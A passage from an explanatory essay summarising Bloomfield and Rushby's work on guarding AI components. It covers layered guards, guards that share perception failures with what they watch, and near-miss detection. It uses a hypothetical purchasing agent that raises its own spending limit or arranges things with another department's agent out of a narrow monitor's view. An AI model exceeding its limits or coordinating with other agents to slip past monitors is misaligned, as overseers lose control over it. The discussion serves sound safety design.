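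The monitor may also need AI to interpret what it is monitoring. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call Guaranteed Safe AI speculative and prefer putting simpler, well-tested guards around AI components. They acknowledge that this is difficult when a guard relies on machine learning to perceive its surroundings, as it may in a self-driving car. If the guard and the car both fail to detect a pedestrian, the guard won't brake. A guard that uses a language model to judge whether a manager's email approves a higher limit could misread the email in the same way as the purchasing agent. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend layering different kinds of guards, with conventionally engineered ones at the bottom.

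They also warn that many serious failures happen when every component works as specified but the components interact in unexpected ways. Often the designers drew the boundary of the system too narrowly. A monitor that watches only the cloud account would miss an arrangement between the purchasing agent and another department's agent, even if both agents followed their own rules.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend relying on recovery when the harm is irreversible or too serious to accept even once. They suggest using the same methods to detect near misses, so that people can act before a system reaches a critical stage. A near miss for the purchasing agent would be a day when it raised the limit and the reviewer reversed the change before the agent could buy anything. A company that looked only at its cloud bill wouldn't notice this.
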